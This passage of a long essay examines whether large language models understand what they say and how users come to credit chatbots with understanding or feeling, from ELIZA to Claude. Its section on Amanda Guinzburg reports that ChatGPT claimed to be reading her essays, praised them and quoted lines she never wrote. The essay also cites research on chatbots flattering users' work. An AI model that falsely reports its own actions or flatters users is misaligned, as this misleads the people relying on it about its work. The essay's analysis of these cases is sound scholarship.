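Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually give a reply that reveals it doesn't understand, whereas Searle's man in the room never makes such a mistake. The norvane questions don't test this prediction well, because the user put everything the LLM needed into words. A question about how to mend a particular shelter would test it better, although a castaway could now send many chatbots a photograph of the shelter. Pictures would not fully satisfy Bender and Koller, who take meaning to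 be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

Norvane is also a problem for the view that understanding strictly requires grounding. The user made it up, so no one has ever touched it. A person who answers her questions relies on words such as "litre" and "freeze", which he has connected with the world on other occasions. So description alone can extend some understanding from grounded words to ungrounded ones. The dispute is then about how much grounding a speaker needs to begin with, and whether an LLM can inherit any from the people who wrote its training text.

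Freire and colleagues point out that the argument from form works only if words get their meaning from speakers' intentions and from things outside language. On other theories, words get their meaning largely from each other. Distributional semantics defines a word's meaning by its relations to other words. Conceptual role semantics, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied to LLMs, defines a concept by the inferences it supports. For example, classifying something as a dog supports the conclusion that it is an animal.

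On such theories, the norvane answers are strong evidence of understanding. The LLM inferred "weighs more per litre" from "shrinks when it freezes", and then inferred "sinks". Anyone who reliably makes these inferences has most of what the theories mean by grasping "dense" and "float". DOCTOR made no such inferences, since it changed MY to YOUR regardless of the words that followed.

Freire and colleagues doubt that conceptual role semantics fits LLMs. They say the patterns in an LLM don't resemble the processing the theory describes, and that these patterns should involve representations of the world that exist before language. But they accept that LLMs can develop internal states that track parts of the world, which weakens the second objection.

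### Predicting and explaining

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do. For example, supposing that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is usually a more practical way to guess its next move than studying its code.

The stance works well on the LLM. Someone who supposes that it "knows" frozen norvane is denser than liquid norvane can predict its next few answers, which they couldn't do by reading its parameters. The stance works badly on DOCTOR, because a user who supposed that the program understood what she said would have wrongly expected a sensible reply to "your spoon is too big".

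Freire and colleagues read the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like, so a sceptic can use it routinely and still hold that LLMs understand nothing. Other philosophers read Dennett as making the stronger claim that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. On that view, the LLM understands floating to the extent that the predictions hold up, and a user who describes it as understanding because this helps her predict what it will do is not mistaken.

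Philosophers who study knowledge usually ask how understanding why ice floats differs from merely knowing that it floats. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) find broad agreement that the difference is a grasp of connections. Stephen Grimm describes this as seeing how the parts of a subject fit together, and Jonathan Kvanvig as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. The most important connections are often explanatory, such as causes and general laws. Someone who grasps them can cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

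The norvane example helps distinguish this ability from recitation. Havlík mentions critics who compare LLMs to students spouting their professors' jargon without understanding it. Such a student could describe the lattice in ice perfectly and then wrongly say that frozen norvane floats on liquid norvane. The user can then ask what would happen if norvane *expanded* by 5% when it froze. A litre of the solid would weigh about 810 grams, less than a litre of the liquid, so the solid would float. An LLM that changes its answer for this reason is doing what these philosophers expect of someone who understands.

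Many of them also require the connections to be correct. An LLM that said ice floats because of trapped air bubbles would fail, however cleverly it applied the idea to norvane. Three right answers are also a small sample, and school exercises include many floating problems with made-up numbers, so a careful examiner would want to test some stranger cases.

The harder problem is what "grasp" means. If it means being able to draw the right conclusions, which was the criterion in Weizenbaum's crucial test, then testing the LLM on more liquids and with harder questions will show how far it has that ability. But if it means a conscious experience of seeing how things fit together, no amount of such testing will show whether the LLM has it.

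### Full agents, or just meaningful sentences

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the boldest position in the debate. *Going Whole Hog* defends the "Whole Hog Thesis" that sophisticated LLMs such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. On this view, the LLM understands why ice floats, believes that frozen norvane would sink and is telling the user so. They refuse to start from low-level details of computation, and call doing so the "Just an X" fallacy. "It's just predicting the next word" is an argument of this type, and so is "She's just a mass of cells".

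According to Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Cappelen and Dever start instead from how observers make sense of chatbots, and hold that philosophers should be slow to distrust these judgements. The comparison with ELIZA is most damaging here, because if surface cues would produce the impression of understanding whether or not a chatbot understands, that impression can't be the foundation of the theory. Cappelen and Dever would do better to rely on judgements based on answers like those about norvane, which don't depend on a warm tone.

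Such answers support only part of the thesis. A user can accept that the LLM understands why ice floats without accepting that it wants anything, so desires and intentions need separate evidence. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions would be if ChatGPT had them.

Stone and Stojnić themselves ask a narrower question. When Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", does the sentence have its ordinary meaning, and is it true? They set out three claims that can't all be right:

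1. Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
2. A sentence is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Bender and colleagues deny that chatbots' sentences are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever deny that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning does not require intentions, even when the speaker is a person.

Their evidence comes from slips. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. Although he never intended to use that word, his sentence is false and he loses the point. A doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

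A follower of the philosopher Paul Grice, who based meaning on speakers' intentions, could answer that these cases are exceptions, because the doctor and the contestant usually mean what they say, whereas an LLM never does if it has no intentions. Stone and Stojnić reply with a theory of what makes something a word. In their view, a speaker produces the word "racket" when the system that produces their speech selects an item that goes back, through a chain of users, to the coining of that word. Marks that a wave happens to leave in the sand have no such history, even if they spell "Spain". An LLM's words do, because the LLM learned them from people's writing and selects among them when it produces text. It doesn't have to intend to follow the conventions of English to produce English words, just as a chess program doesn't have to intend to follow the rules of chess to make a move.

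So when the LLM prints that frozen norvane would sink, the sentence is about sinking and is correct, even if the LLM understands nothing. Stone and Stojnić don't claim that chatbots have minds or understand anyone. A user who takes a chatbot's sentence to mean what it ordinarily means is therefore not yet reading too much into it. If she goes on to conclude something about the system that produced the sentence, she needs further evidence.

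Stone and Stojnić think the ordinary meaning of chatbots' sentences helps produce the ELIZA effect. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It printed "I am actually reading them—every word", although it had not retrieved them, and it quoted lines she had never written. Its sentences could be false, and could mislead her about what ChatGPT could do, only because they meant something. DOCTOR's stock remark I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY was misleading in the same way, since its ordinary meaning suggests the program had understood something.

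### Degrees and kinds

Searle's argument treats understanding as all or nothing. On a *graded* account, understanding comes in degrees, as a command of French does. Someone who can explain only why ice floats on water understands less than someone who can also work out what frozen norvane does. On a *pluralist* account, there are several kinds of understanding, and a person or a machine may have much of one and little of another. A skater knows how ice behaves under a blade but may not know why it floats. The two accounts are compatible.

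Mitchell and Krakauer are pluralists about understanding. They say that people understand through concepts, which are internal models of things and events that include what causes what. Such models are compact and need little data. Astronomy moved toward models of this kind, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short causal account based on gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether LLMs form anything similar, or whether talk of understanding in LLMs is simply a category error. But they suggest that a system that succeeds through statistical correlations on an enormous scale might have a new mode of understanding. They write of "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts" and compare such a system with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

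Mitchell and Krakauer also expect LLMs to do better on problems that call for huge quantities of recorded knowledge, and people to do better on problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms. Norvane is a problem of the second sort, since it comes with two numbers and one principle. If LLMs did well on many such problems, either they have something like the human mode of understanding or correlations are enough to solve more problems than Mitchell and Krakauer expected. The two were writing about models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so their expectations need checking against newer ones.

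Beckmann and Queloz combine kinds with an order of rank. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels by what a system connects:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. A system with this understanding of ice treats "ice", "frozen water", the French "glace" and a photograph of an iceberg as cases of the same thing.
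- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that ice floats on water, and can keep track of changes, such as that the ice in this glass has melted.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through the rule behind them. Weight per litre explains why ice and oil float on water, and why frozen norvane would sink in liquid norvane.

Beckmann and Queloz match each level to a form of organisation that researchers can look for inside a model. They cite findings at every level, though their main example of principled understanding is a small network trained on a single kind of arithmetic. The norvane answers are what a principled understanding of floating would produce, but Beckmann and Queloz would not accept them as proof, because they see an LLM as a "motley mix of mechanisms". Memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures run side by side, and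 they compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise. Even wide success does not reveal which mechanisms produced the answers. They therefore want to ask which mechanisms produce a given answer, and how high those mechanisms rank among the levels, instead of asking whether LLMs understand.

They also distinguish *crystallised* understanding, where a system acquired a principle in training and can apply it, from *fluid* understanding, where it can discover an unfamiliar principle while working on the problem. Norvane requires only crystallised understanding, because the rule about weight per litre is in textbooks. To test fluid understanding, the user would have to show the LLM a few objects floating and sinking according to a rule she made up, then ask it to predict whether the next one will float.

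Beckmann and Queloz thought LLMs were weak at fluid understanding, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence is now dated, since later models have done much better on the original puzzles. A sceptic may still ask how far practice on similar puzzles has made ARC-AGI a test of crystallised rather than fluid understanding.

### How much, and of what kind

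Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect comparatively, as reading in "far more" understanding than is warranted. On the view that understanding comes in degrees and in more than one kind, anyone who claims a user has fallen for the effect has to say what the user believed and how far that belief went beyond the evidence. The claim can hold for some of the user's beliefs and not others.

| What the user believes | If she is using DOCTOR | If she is asking the LLM about norvane |
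| --- | --- | --- |
| It recognises different words for the same kind of thing | Almost wholly an overestimate: the script tags some words for family members, but not "boyfriend" | Supported if the answers stay right when she rewords the questions |
| It keeps track of the situation she describes | An overestimate: it discards nearly everything she types | Supported for a short description; a long one with many changes would test it harder |
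| It can apply an explanation to a new case | An overestimate: it has no explanations to apply | Some support from three answers, and more if it copes with stranger liquids |
| It knows what ice feels like | An overestimate | No support from any of the answers |

A sceptic who denied that the LLM could do anything in the table would be underestimating it.

The usual objection to treating understanding as a matter of degree is that it makes the word meaningless. DOCTOR's script, for example, puts MOTHER and FATHER under one tag. If that counts as a little conceptual understanding, then a filing cabinet with labelled drawers has a little too, and saying that an LLM understands "to some degree" is uninformative.

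The objection holds for the bare phrase "to some degree", but a word can apply in degrees and still not apply to everything. People speak French more or less well, but a tourist who can say only "bonjour" doesn't speak it. Beckmann and Queloz likewise say that a model which relies purely on memorised answers or shallow shortcuts fails to understand.

Havlík's example of a picture program suggests a way to distinguish systems that understand from those that don't. The program offers three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds, and when someone types "red circle on the sea" it picks the matching items. Nobody thinks it understands the phrase, and a longer menu would not change that. A program that could draw things not on its menu would have to work differently, and that difference is a better basis for the distinction than the number of menu items.

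A graded claim can also be more informative than a plain yes. "It understands floating" is hard to refute, because its defender can call any mistake a lapse. A quick test could refute a more specific claim, such as "It applies the rule about weight per litre to liquids that are new to it, but makes mistakes when more than two of them are in the tank."

Pluralists about understanding face a stronger form of the objection. If whatever an LLM does counts as its own kind of understanding, no failure could show that it lacks understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer avoid this objection as long as they say which problems each mode of understanding should handle well, because poor performance on those problems could then show that they are wrong.

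Some critics object even to terms weaker than "understanding". Freire and colleagues describe a proposal by Ilker Yildirim and L.A. Paul to credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded, conceptual grasp. Goddu and colleagues replied that LLMs don't know anything, and that granting them even part of human knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous" because it misleads people about the technology's limits. They may well be right that people would be misled, since "has instrumental knowledge of physics" is easily heard as "knows physics". That is a reason to state the limits every time, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to grade. A listener told only that LLMs know nothing would also be misled, and would expect the norvane answers to be wrong.

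Searle could accept every entry in the table and say that it ranks simulations of understanding. He and someone who thinks understanding comes in degrees would then expect the same answers to the next question about norvane, so no answer could settle their disagreement. Nor could any answer settle the matter for a sceptic who bases the ELIZA charge on Searle's argument. That sceptic would have to apply the charge to every user who attributes understanding to a computer, however carefully the user had tested it.

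## Reports of people convinced by chatbots

Most of the evidence that ELIZA convinced anyone comes from Weizenbaum, and the best-known part is a story about his secretary. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote two versions in *Weizenbaum's secretary*. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to talk with it. He watched her type a few sentences, then she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He wrote that she knew, of course, that she was talking to a machine. He told the story again in his 1976 book, shortly before the remark about "delusional thinking" in normal people.

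Weizenbaum recorded only what the secretary did, so we don't know what she believed. Someone writing in a diary would also ask a person reading over her shoulder to go away, without thinking that the diary understands her. The secretary may have felt that the program understood her. She may also have wanted to type something that her boss shouldn't see, or disliked having him watch while she tried out his invention. In another version of the story, Weizenbaum tells her that he can read the logs of every conversation, and she is outraged at the invasion of her privacy. She could object to him reading her words whether or not she thought the program understood them.

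Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam objected to his interpretation in an interview for the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The ELIZA Effect*. She had always heard arrogance in the story, as if its point were how stupid the secretary had been to mistake the exchange for real communication. In her view, the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings and was willing to accept what was there, and her father "totally misses the human need". He was perhaps less scornful than that, since he also wrote that programmers often form strong emotional ties to their computers after short exposures. But her explanation is at least as good as his, and it requires much less delusion on the secretary's part.

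Nobody has published the secretary's own account. In *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*, published in The Conversation, Rebecca Roach describes searching Weizenbaum's papers and MIT's administrative records. She found letters that mention a secretary, but no name. Berry and Ciston announced in August 2024 that they were fairly certain of the name and were debating how to acknowledge her. Without her account, anyone who cites her as someone ELIZA convinced is relying on her employer's interpretation of one sentence.

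### What the other early reports describe

Weizenbaum remarked in 1966 that some subjects were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. Theirs was a different mistake, because someone who thinks a person in another room is typing the replies attributes understanding to that person, not to a computer. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes an unnamed MIT professor as amazed at how far people "did not understand they were talking to a computer". The secretary knew she was talking to a computer, so her case is closer to that of today's chatbot users, who nearly always know this too.

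Weizenbaum told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists in the Cambridge area were "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. They may have thought that it understood patients, or only that patients would benefit from talking to it, as they could from keeping a diary.

The best independent evidence comes from researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, who used ELIZA with a different script to study conversation. They wrote in 1967, in a passage Shrager quotes, that the plausible conversations such machines produce often led to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer". So some people credited the machine with intelligence, and others disagreed. The researchers treated these disputes as a distraction and didn't study them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how users made sense of a chatbot's replies, but never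 published his research. Weizenbaum himself had asked what a subject who knew he was talking to a machine would come to believe about it. He outlined a paper on experiments with ELIZA, but as far as Shrager knows, he never ran the experiments or finished the paper.

*Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), by Berry, Ciston, Hay, Shrager and others, adds source code and unpublished conversations from the MIT archives. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) summarise the book as arguing that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform, not merely the simple therapist that people imagine. According to the Los Angeles Times, people wrote other scripts that let it converse about mathematics, poetry, colour, France and New England. This corrects the history of the software, but it doesn't show that DOCTOR, the therapist script, was any better at following a patient's story than previously thought.

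The archive also shows that Weizenbaum revised the user's half of the famous conversation. Berry and Ciston compared several versions. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father and never mentions her mother, but in the version published in 1966, she hopes to get along with her mother. Weizenbaum called her a "user" in some publications and a "young lady" in others, and later writers often confused her with the secretary. Berry and Ciston think he probably combined several conversations, and consider the possibility that the young woman never existed.

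### Belief and playing along

Users who seem convinced by a chatbot may be playing along with it. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studied people's relationships with computers, described two groups of ELIZA users in *The Second Self* (1984). Some tried to "psych out" the program and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it. Turkle thought they wanted to maintain the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them.

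To avoid such questions, a user has to know roughly where the program will fail. Someone who avoids typing "your spoon is too big" already suspects that the program can't handle it. But to an observer, this user looks just like a believer. Both type long, sincere messages and get fairly sensible replies, partly because neither has given the program anything difficult.

Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computer games and digital fiction, argued in 2008 that ELIZA's illusion of understanding breaks easily and that long sessions with the program usually turn into play. Some players try to make it print ridiculous things, while others help it stay coherent. He compares this to the willing suspension of disbelief. A theatregoer can cry at Cordelia's death while knowing that the actress is alive, and someone who tells her troubles to ELIZA's DOCTOR script may likewise not believe that the program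 is listening.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, wrote that a user does much to make ELIZA's replies plausible but will not defend the illusion of being understood "against all odds". This account fits Turkle's and Wardrip-Fruin's observations better than his later remarks about powerful delusions do. None of the three counted users, so "many more" and "usually" are the impressions of experienced observers.

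The users in these reports may not have been talking to the same program. Hardly anyone outside MIT used Weizenbaum's original. Shrager traces how Bernie Cosell's copy of ELIZA, written in the programming language Lisp, spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed another version, which hobbyists typed into their home computers.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

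In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient (The Convivial Society, *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*). Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss write in ScienceAlert that he also claimed LaMDA had interests and that people should use it only with its consent. These claims are about the capacity to feel, and they go well beyond the claim that LaMDA understood what he typed.

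His evidence was what LaMDA wrote in their conversations. Google had not released the system to the public at the time, so outsiders couldn't question it themselves. With access, they could have checked whether LaMDA followed an argument or kept track of a story, but not whether it felt anything, because a network trained on human writing can produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any.

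Lemoine worked for the company that built the system, so his case counts against the idea that only people who know nothing about computers make such claims.

### Dawkins and Claude

In his essays of May 2026, Dawkins claimed that Claude understood his novel and that Claude was conscious. Koplin and Moss point out that he didn't express certainty about consciousness, despite having told Claude "you bloody well are!" In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) challenges anyone who denies that such machines are conscious to say what further evidence would persuade them.

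Some of Dawkins's evidence is easy to check. In 1950 Alan Turing imagined testing a machine by asking for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude produced one in a couple of seconds, followed by others in Burns's Scots, in Gaelic and in the styles of Keats, Kipling and several more poets. Anyone can repeat the request and show the results to good readers of poetry, including a Gaelic speaker for the Gaelic version, without telling them who or what wrote the poems. If these readers thought the sonnets were good, that would be evidence of skill with verse, but Dawkins would need a further argument to show that Claude is conscious.

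Claude's answer to "what is it like to be Claude?" is much weaker evidence. Claude wrote that it was uncertain about its inner life and mentioned Thomas Nagel's paper on what it is like to be a bat, which Gleick says was no doubt in the training text. Koplin and Moss report that Claude's designers instruct it to treat questions about its own consciousness as unresolved. Claude would therefore have given a similar answer whether or not it had an inner life.

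The blog post *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* quotes an exchange that especially struck Dawkins. He told his chatbot, which he had renamed Claudia, that he had come back to the conversation because of restless legs syndrome. It replied, "I am glad." When he asked why, it explained that it was glad he had returned, and admitted that this was "not a good look for Claudia". He answered that the slip suggested it valued his friendship, and called the slip, in one way, the most human thing it had said.

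A more mundane explanation is that "I am glad" was a misplaced pleasantry and the rest was a plausible excuse. Someone could partly test this by returning to the same point in the conversation and asking for the explanation twenty times. If the chatbot gave a different reason each time, the one that moved Dawkins probably did not report what caused the slip. Getting the same reason twenty times would be less conclusive, because that excuse might just be the most likely continuation.

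Dawkins also helped to create the character he was judging. According to Church Times, he said that he proposed the name Claudia, "and she was pleased", and that the two "sadly agreed" that she would die when he deleted the file. A chatbot's agreement is poor evidence of a separate mind when the user has supplied the idea.

By his own standard, the more "prolonged, rigorous and searching" the interrogation, the stronger the conviction of consciousness should be. His conversations were prolonged, lasting nearly two days by his account. But in passages that Gleick quotes, he says that he feels uncomfortable about trying the chatbot's patience with too many questions, and that he doesn't tell it when he suspects it isn't conscious, for fear of hurting its feelings. Turkle's users also held back questions that might have spoiled the conversation, which a searching interrogator can't do.

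Gleick calls Dawkins's belief a delusion and an example of the ELIZA effect. He complains that Dawkins knows he was sending text to servers that processed it and returned more text, but "prefers not to look behind the curtain". This is a fair criticism of Dawkins's method, but the servers would process and return text whether or not Claude understood the novel, and we learn far less about Claude from this description than we learn about DOCTOR from its script. Gleick also mocks the idea that Claudia was pleased, "as if an algorithm could be pleased". He may well be right that an algorithm can't be, but he is assuming the answer to the question Dawkins was asking.

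### Guinzburg and the unread essays

Stone and Stojnić recount that Amanda Guinzburg wanted ChatGPT's help choosing which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. Because she had written the essays, she could check its answers herself. ChatGPT offered to pick the strongest, and she asked, "How will you know?" It replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would, with an eye for voice, craft and structure. She sent a link, and ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece" with "unflinching emotional clarity".

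She became suspicious when its comments on a later essay didn't mention Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether it was reading her essays. The reply praised "that Madonna line" and quoted a phrase about Instagram, but she had supplied both names in her question and hadn't written the quoted phrase. When she pointed this out, ChatGPT responded that it could usually read articles on Medium, which hosted her first essay, but had trouble with those on Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

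She had credited ChatGPT with reading her essays, but a comparison with the texts showed that it had not. Gleick's guess about flattery lacked an observed example, and her case provides one, since ChatGPT gave warm, literary-sounding praise to work it had never opened. Stone and Stojnić also cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots reliably give more positive feedback on work the user is invested in. A novelist should therefore give little weight to a chatbot's praise, and more to a remark about chapter nine that only makes sense to someone who has followed chapter two.

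Stone and Stojnić say that ChatGPT seems designed to facilitate the ELIZA effect. Guinzburg is an awkward example of it, though, because she asked a sceptical question before she sent anything and received a plain statement that ChatGPT would read the essays. She believed a false statement, which is a different mistake from finding sympathy in a stock phrase. Her exchange also doesn't show how ChatGPT would have responded to the essays if she had pasted them in.

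### How many users are like this

Published cases can't show how common such beliefs are, because people write about striking experiences with chatbots and not ordinary ones. Suppose that 100 million people use chatbots and that one in a million comes to believe that the chatbot is a conscious friend. Newspapers could then report a new case every week for almost two years, from only 100 people. Their coverage might be much the same if the true figure were one in ten.

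Cases are also more likely to be reported when the person is famous or the mistake is embarrassing. Dawkins's reputation as a sceptic made his essays news. A user who ignored a correct answer because she wrongly decided that the chatbot had *not* understood her would have nothing to report, and might never discover her mistake.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter, who in 1995 defined the ELIZA effect as an error, publicly revised his view of machines in 2023. In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he called the opinion that everything ChatGPT prints is inherently meaningless "misleading and misled." He said of such systems, "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using."

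His argument started from a program he had written in the 1960s that produced random grammatical sentences. He asked himself why its words meant nothing while his own meant something, and decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and consistently over a long time. His program's words tracked nothing, but he thought the new systems' words tracked things "a great deal". ChatGPT had recently offered him a proof that every number of the form $3n+1$ is odd, which is false for $n=1$, but he thought such nonsense was becoming rarer.

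Hofstadter went from meaning to ideas, from ideas to thinking, and from thinking to "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows where we are on it. The first step, attributing meaning, is the best supported, since people can check whether a system's words match the facts. Someone can accept that step without accepting the others. Hofstadter also said that with ChatGPT "it feels like there is something more there that merits the word I", whereas the automated voice at his pharmacy gives him no such feeling. This is an impression like anyone else's, and he isn't immune to the error he named in others.

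His test for meaning seems close to the one he used in 1995, when he objected that an analogy program's "water" was connected to almost nothing. He has reached a different verdict on the new systems, but in 1995 he had looked at what the program's makers gave it, while in the interview he relied on the new systems' output.

*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post that circulated the interview, notes that he had publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 but had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014. He told Kim that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He said the events that shook this belief included Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Go programs' victories over some of the best players.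 A chess program doesn't flatter its opponent or call itself "I", so the ELIZA effect can't account for that part of his change of mind.

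## What users attribute: competence and feeling

Surveys can show how common a belief about chatbots is, which individual stories can't, but only if they ask which capacity people have in mind. Someone who says a chatbot "understands me" may mean that it grasped what she said or that it cares about her. Either is possible without the other, as when a court interpreter follows a widow's testimony without being moved by it, or a dog comforts her without understanding what she says.

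In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found a similar division in how people think about minds in general. They asked people to compare characters such as a baby, a dog, God and a robot on a list of mental capacities, and the answers varied mainly along two dimensions. *Agency*, the capacity to think and act, includes planning and memory. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, includes pain, fear and joy. People credited the baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and God with the reverse. They gave the robot some agency but hardly any experience.

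In these results, recognising other people's emotions was associated with agency. A user who says that a chatbot knows how she feels may therefore be crediting it only with a skill. This skill can be separate from sympathy in people too. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) cites a study of patients with brain lesions, in which damage to one area impaired emotional empathy (sharing another person's feelings) and damage to another impaired cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels).

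People who turn to chatbots for emotional support disagree about what they are getting. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), one participant said Claude "actually cares about people". Another could not trust an AI as they would a human, because they knew all of its output was "generative".

Researchers can check users' ratings of a system's agency against its performance. If users respond to ability and not only to cues, these ratings should rise when the system improves and fall when it makes mistakes. There is no agreed measure of a chatbot's feelings, so researchers can only ask which cues raise or lower ratings of experience.

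### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one such cue, how other people describe LLMs. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how LLMs learn from data, but differed in one section, which the researchers modelled on Dennett's three ways of explaining what a system does. One video explained the mechanism by which an LLM produces text, and another the tasks it suits. The third took the intentional stance and presented LLMs as possible companions with intentions of their own.

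All participants then rated to what extent LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings formed three clusters, which Chen and colleagues informally call cognitive, emotional and physiological, and which averaged 4.60, 1.75 and 1.12 respectively. Participants saw LLMs much as people in 2007 saw the robot, as something that can think a fair amount but barely feels.

These labels can mislead. The cognitive cluster includes "doing computations", on which a pocket calculator would rate highly, so a high average does not mean that people think LLMs understand what they are told. The emotional cluster includes having thoughts, having intentions and holding beliefs, none of which is an emotion. Participants rated this cluster low and the cognitive cluster, which includes "knowing things", high, although philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing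 it. Perhaps participants meant that an LLM knows things in the way an encyclopedia contains them.

The companion video raised the average cognitive rating to 5.00, from 4.47 in the other groups combined, and the average emotional rating by the same amount, from 1.62 to 2.15. Overall ratings were still higher when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned. Nobody in the experiment had seen an LLM do anything better, so this is clear evidence that a cue can change estimates of ability. It isn't quite evidence of the ELIZA effect, which concerns a computer's own words. The participants heard a narrator who seemed well informed, and believing such a person is often reasonable.

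The machine video, a five-minute account of how LLMs produce text, had no measurable effect on ratings of mental capacities. This counts against Weizenbaum's early hope that explaining a program would dispel its magic. The emotional ratings were already too low to fall much, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen considerably. A likely reason they didn't is that the video contained nothing as damaging to the impression of understanding as DOCTOR's list of templates. Its viewers even had warmer feelings about LLMs than people who watched no video.

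Outside the laboratory, people meet all three descriptions at once. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates it identifies is over what an AI system is, with views ranging from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. The study examines how people make sense of AI and does not compare their views with a measure of what the systems could do. Comparing the two rounds of interviews would not show whether views followed the systems' abilities either, because public interest surged between the rounds while the systems were also improving.

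### Which cues suggest feeling

Some surveys seem to show that people attribute much more feeling to LLMs than Chen and colleagues found. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports one in which most US participants attributed at least some form of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, to LLMs. But most participants can attribute some consciousness even when the average rating is low. If 60 out of 100 people chose 2 on a seven-point scale where 1 means none, and the other 40 chose 1, the average would be only 1.6.

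In the same survey, people who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to LLMs. They may have seen more of what LLMs can do, or read more sentences beginning with "I feel". People who find chatbots lifelike may also use them more. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, another survey found that the impression of consciousness in an LLM's dialogue depended less on how much the LLM seemed to know than on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection. DOCTOR's stock remark "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY" has the same form, but DOCTOR produced it without reflecting.

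The same cue sometimes increased one respondent's attribution of consciousness and reduced another's. A reader who knows that LLMs learn from human writing might well become more suspicious when one describes its feelings. Any account of the ELIZA effect as a reflex everyone shares has to explain such readers.

### When the system makes mistakes

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, each after reading a response from "Theta", a fictitious LLM. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area "has been completely banned". Some participants rated LLMs' mental capacities before the task and others after it.

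Participants chose the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it contradicted itself. They agreed with 71% of its correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had picked questions that few people could answer, so a contradiction was the only sign of error most participants could detect. Users can judge a system's ability only by the signs they can detect, so a confident, coherent falsehood looks competent to someone who doesn't know the subject.

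Using Theta lowered some ratings. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already done the task rated LLMs' cognitive capacities 5.41 on average, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. In the tool group, the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. Ratings for the emotional cluster did not change. We'd expect this pattern if people revise their view of a system's ability after watching it make mistakes. But the evidence is weak, because the effect did not appear reliably when the researchers combined the groups that had watched a video, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. The second study also used only five items from the emotional cluster (free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness), so it did not test whether mistakes affect the belief that a chatbot feels joy or pain.

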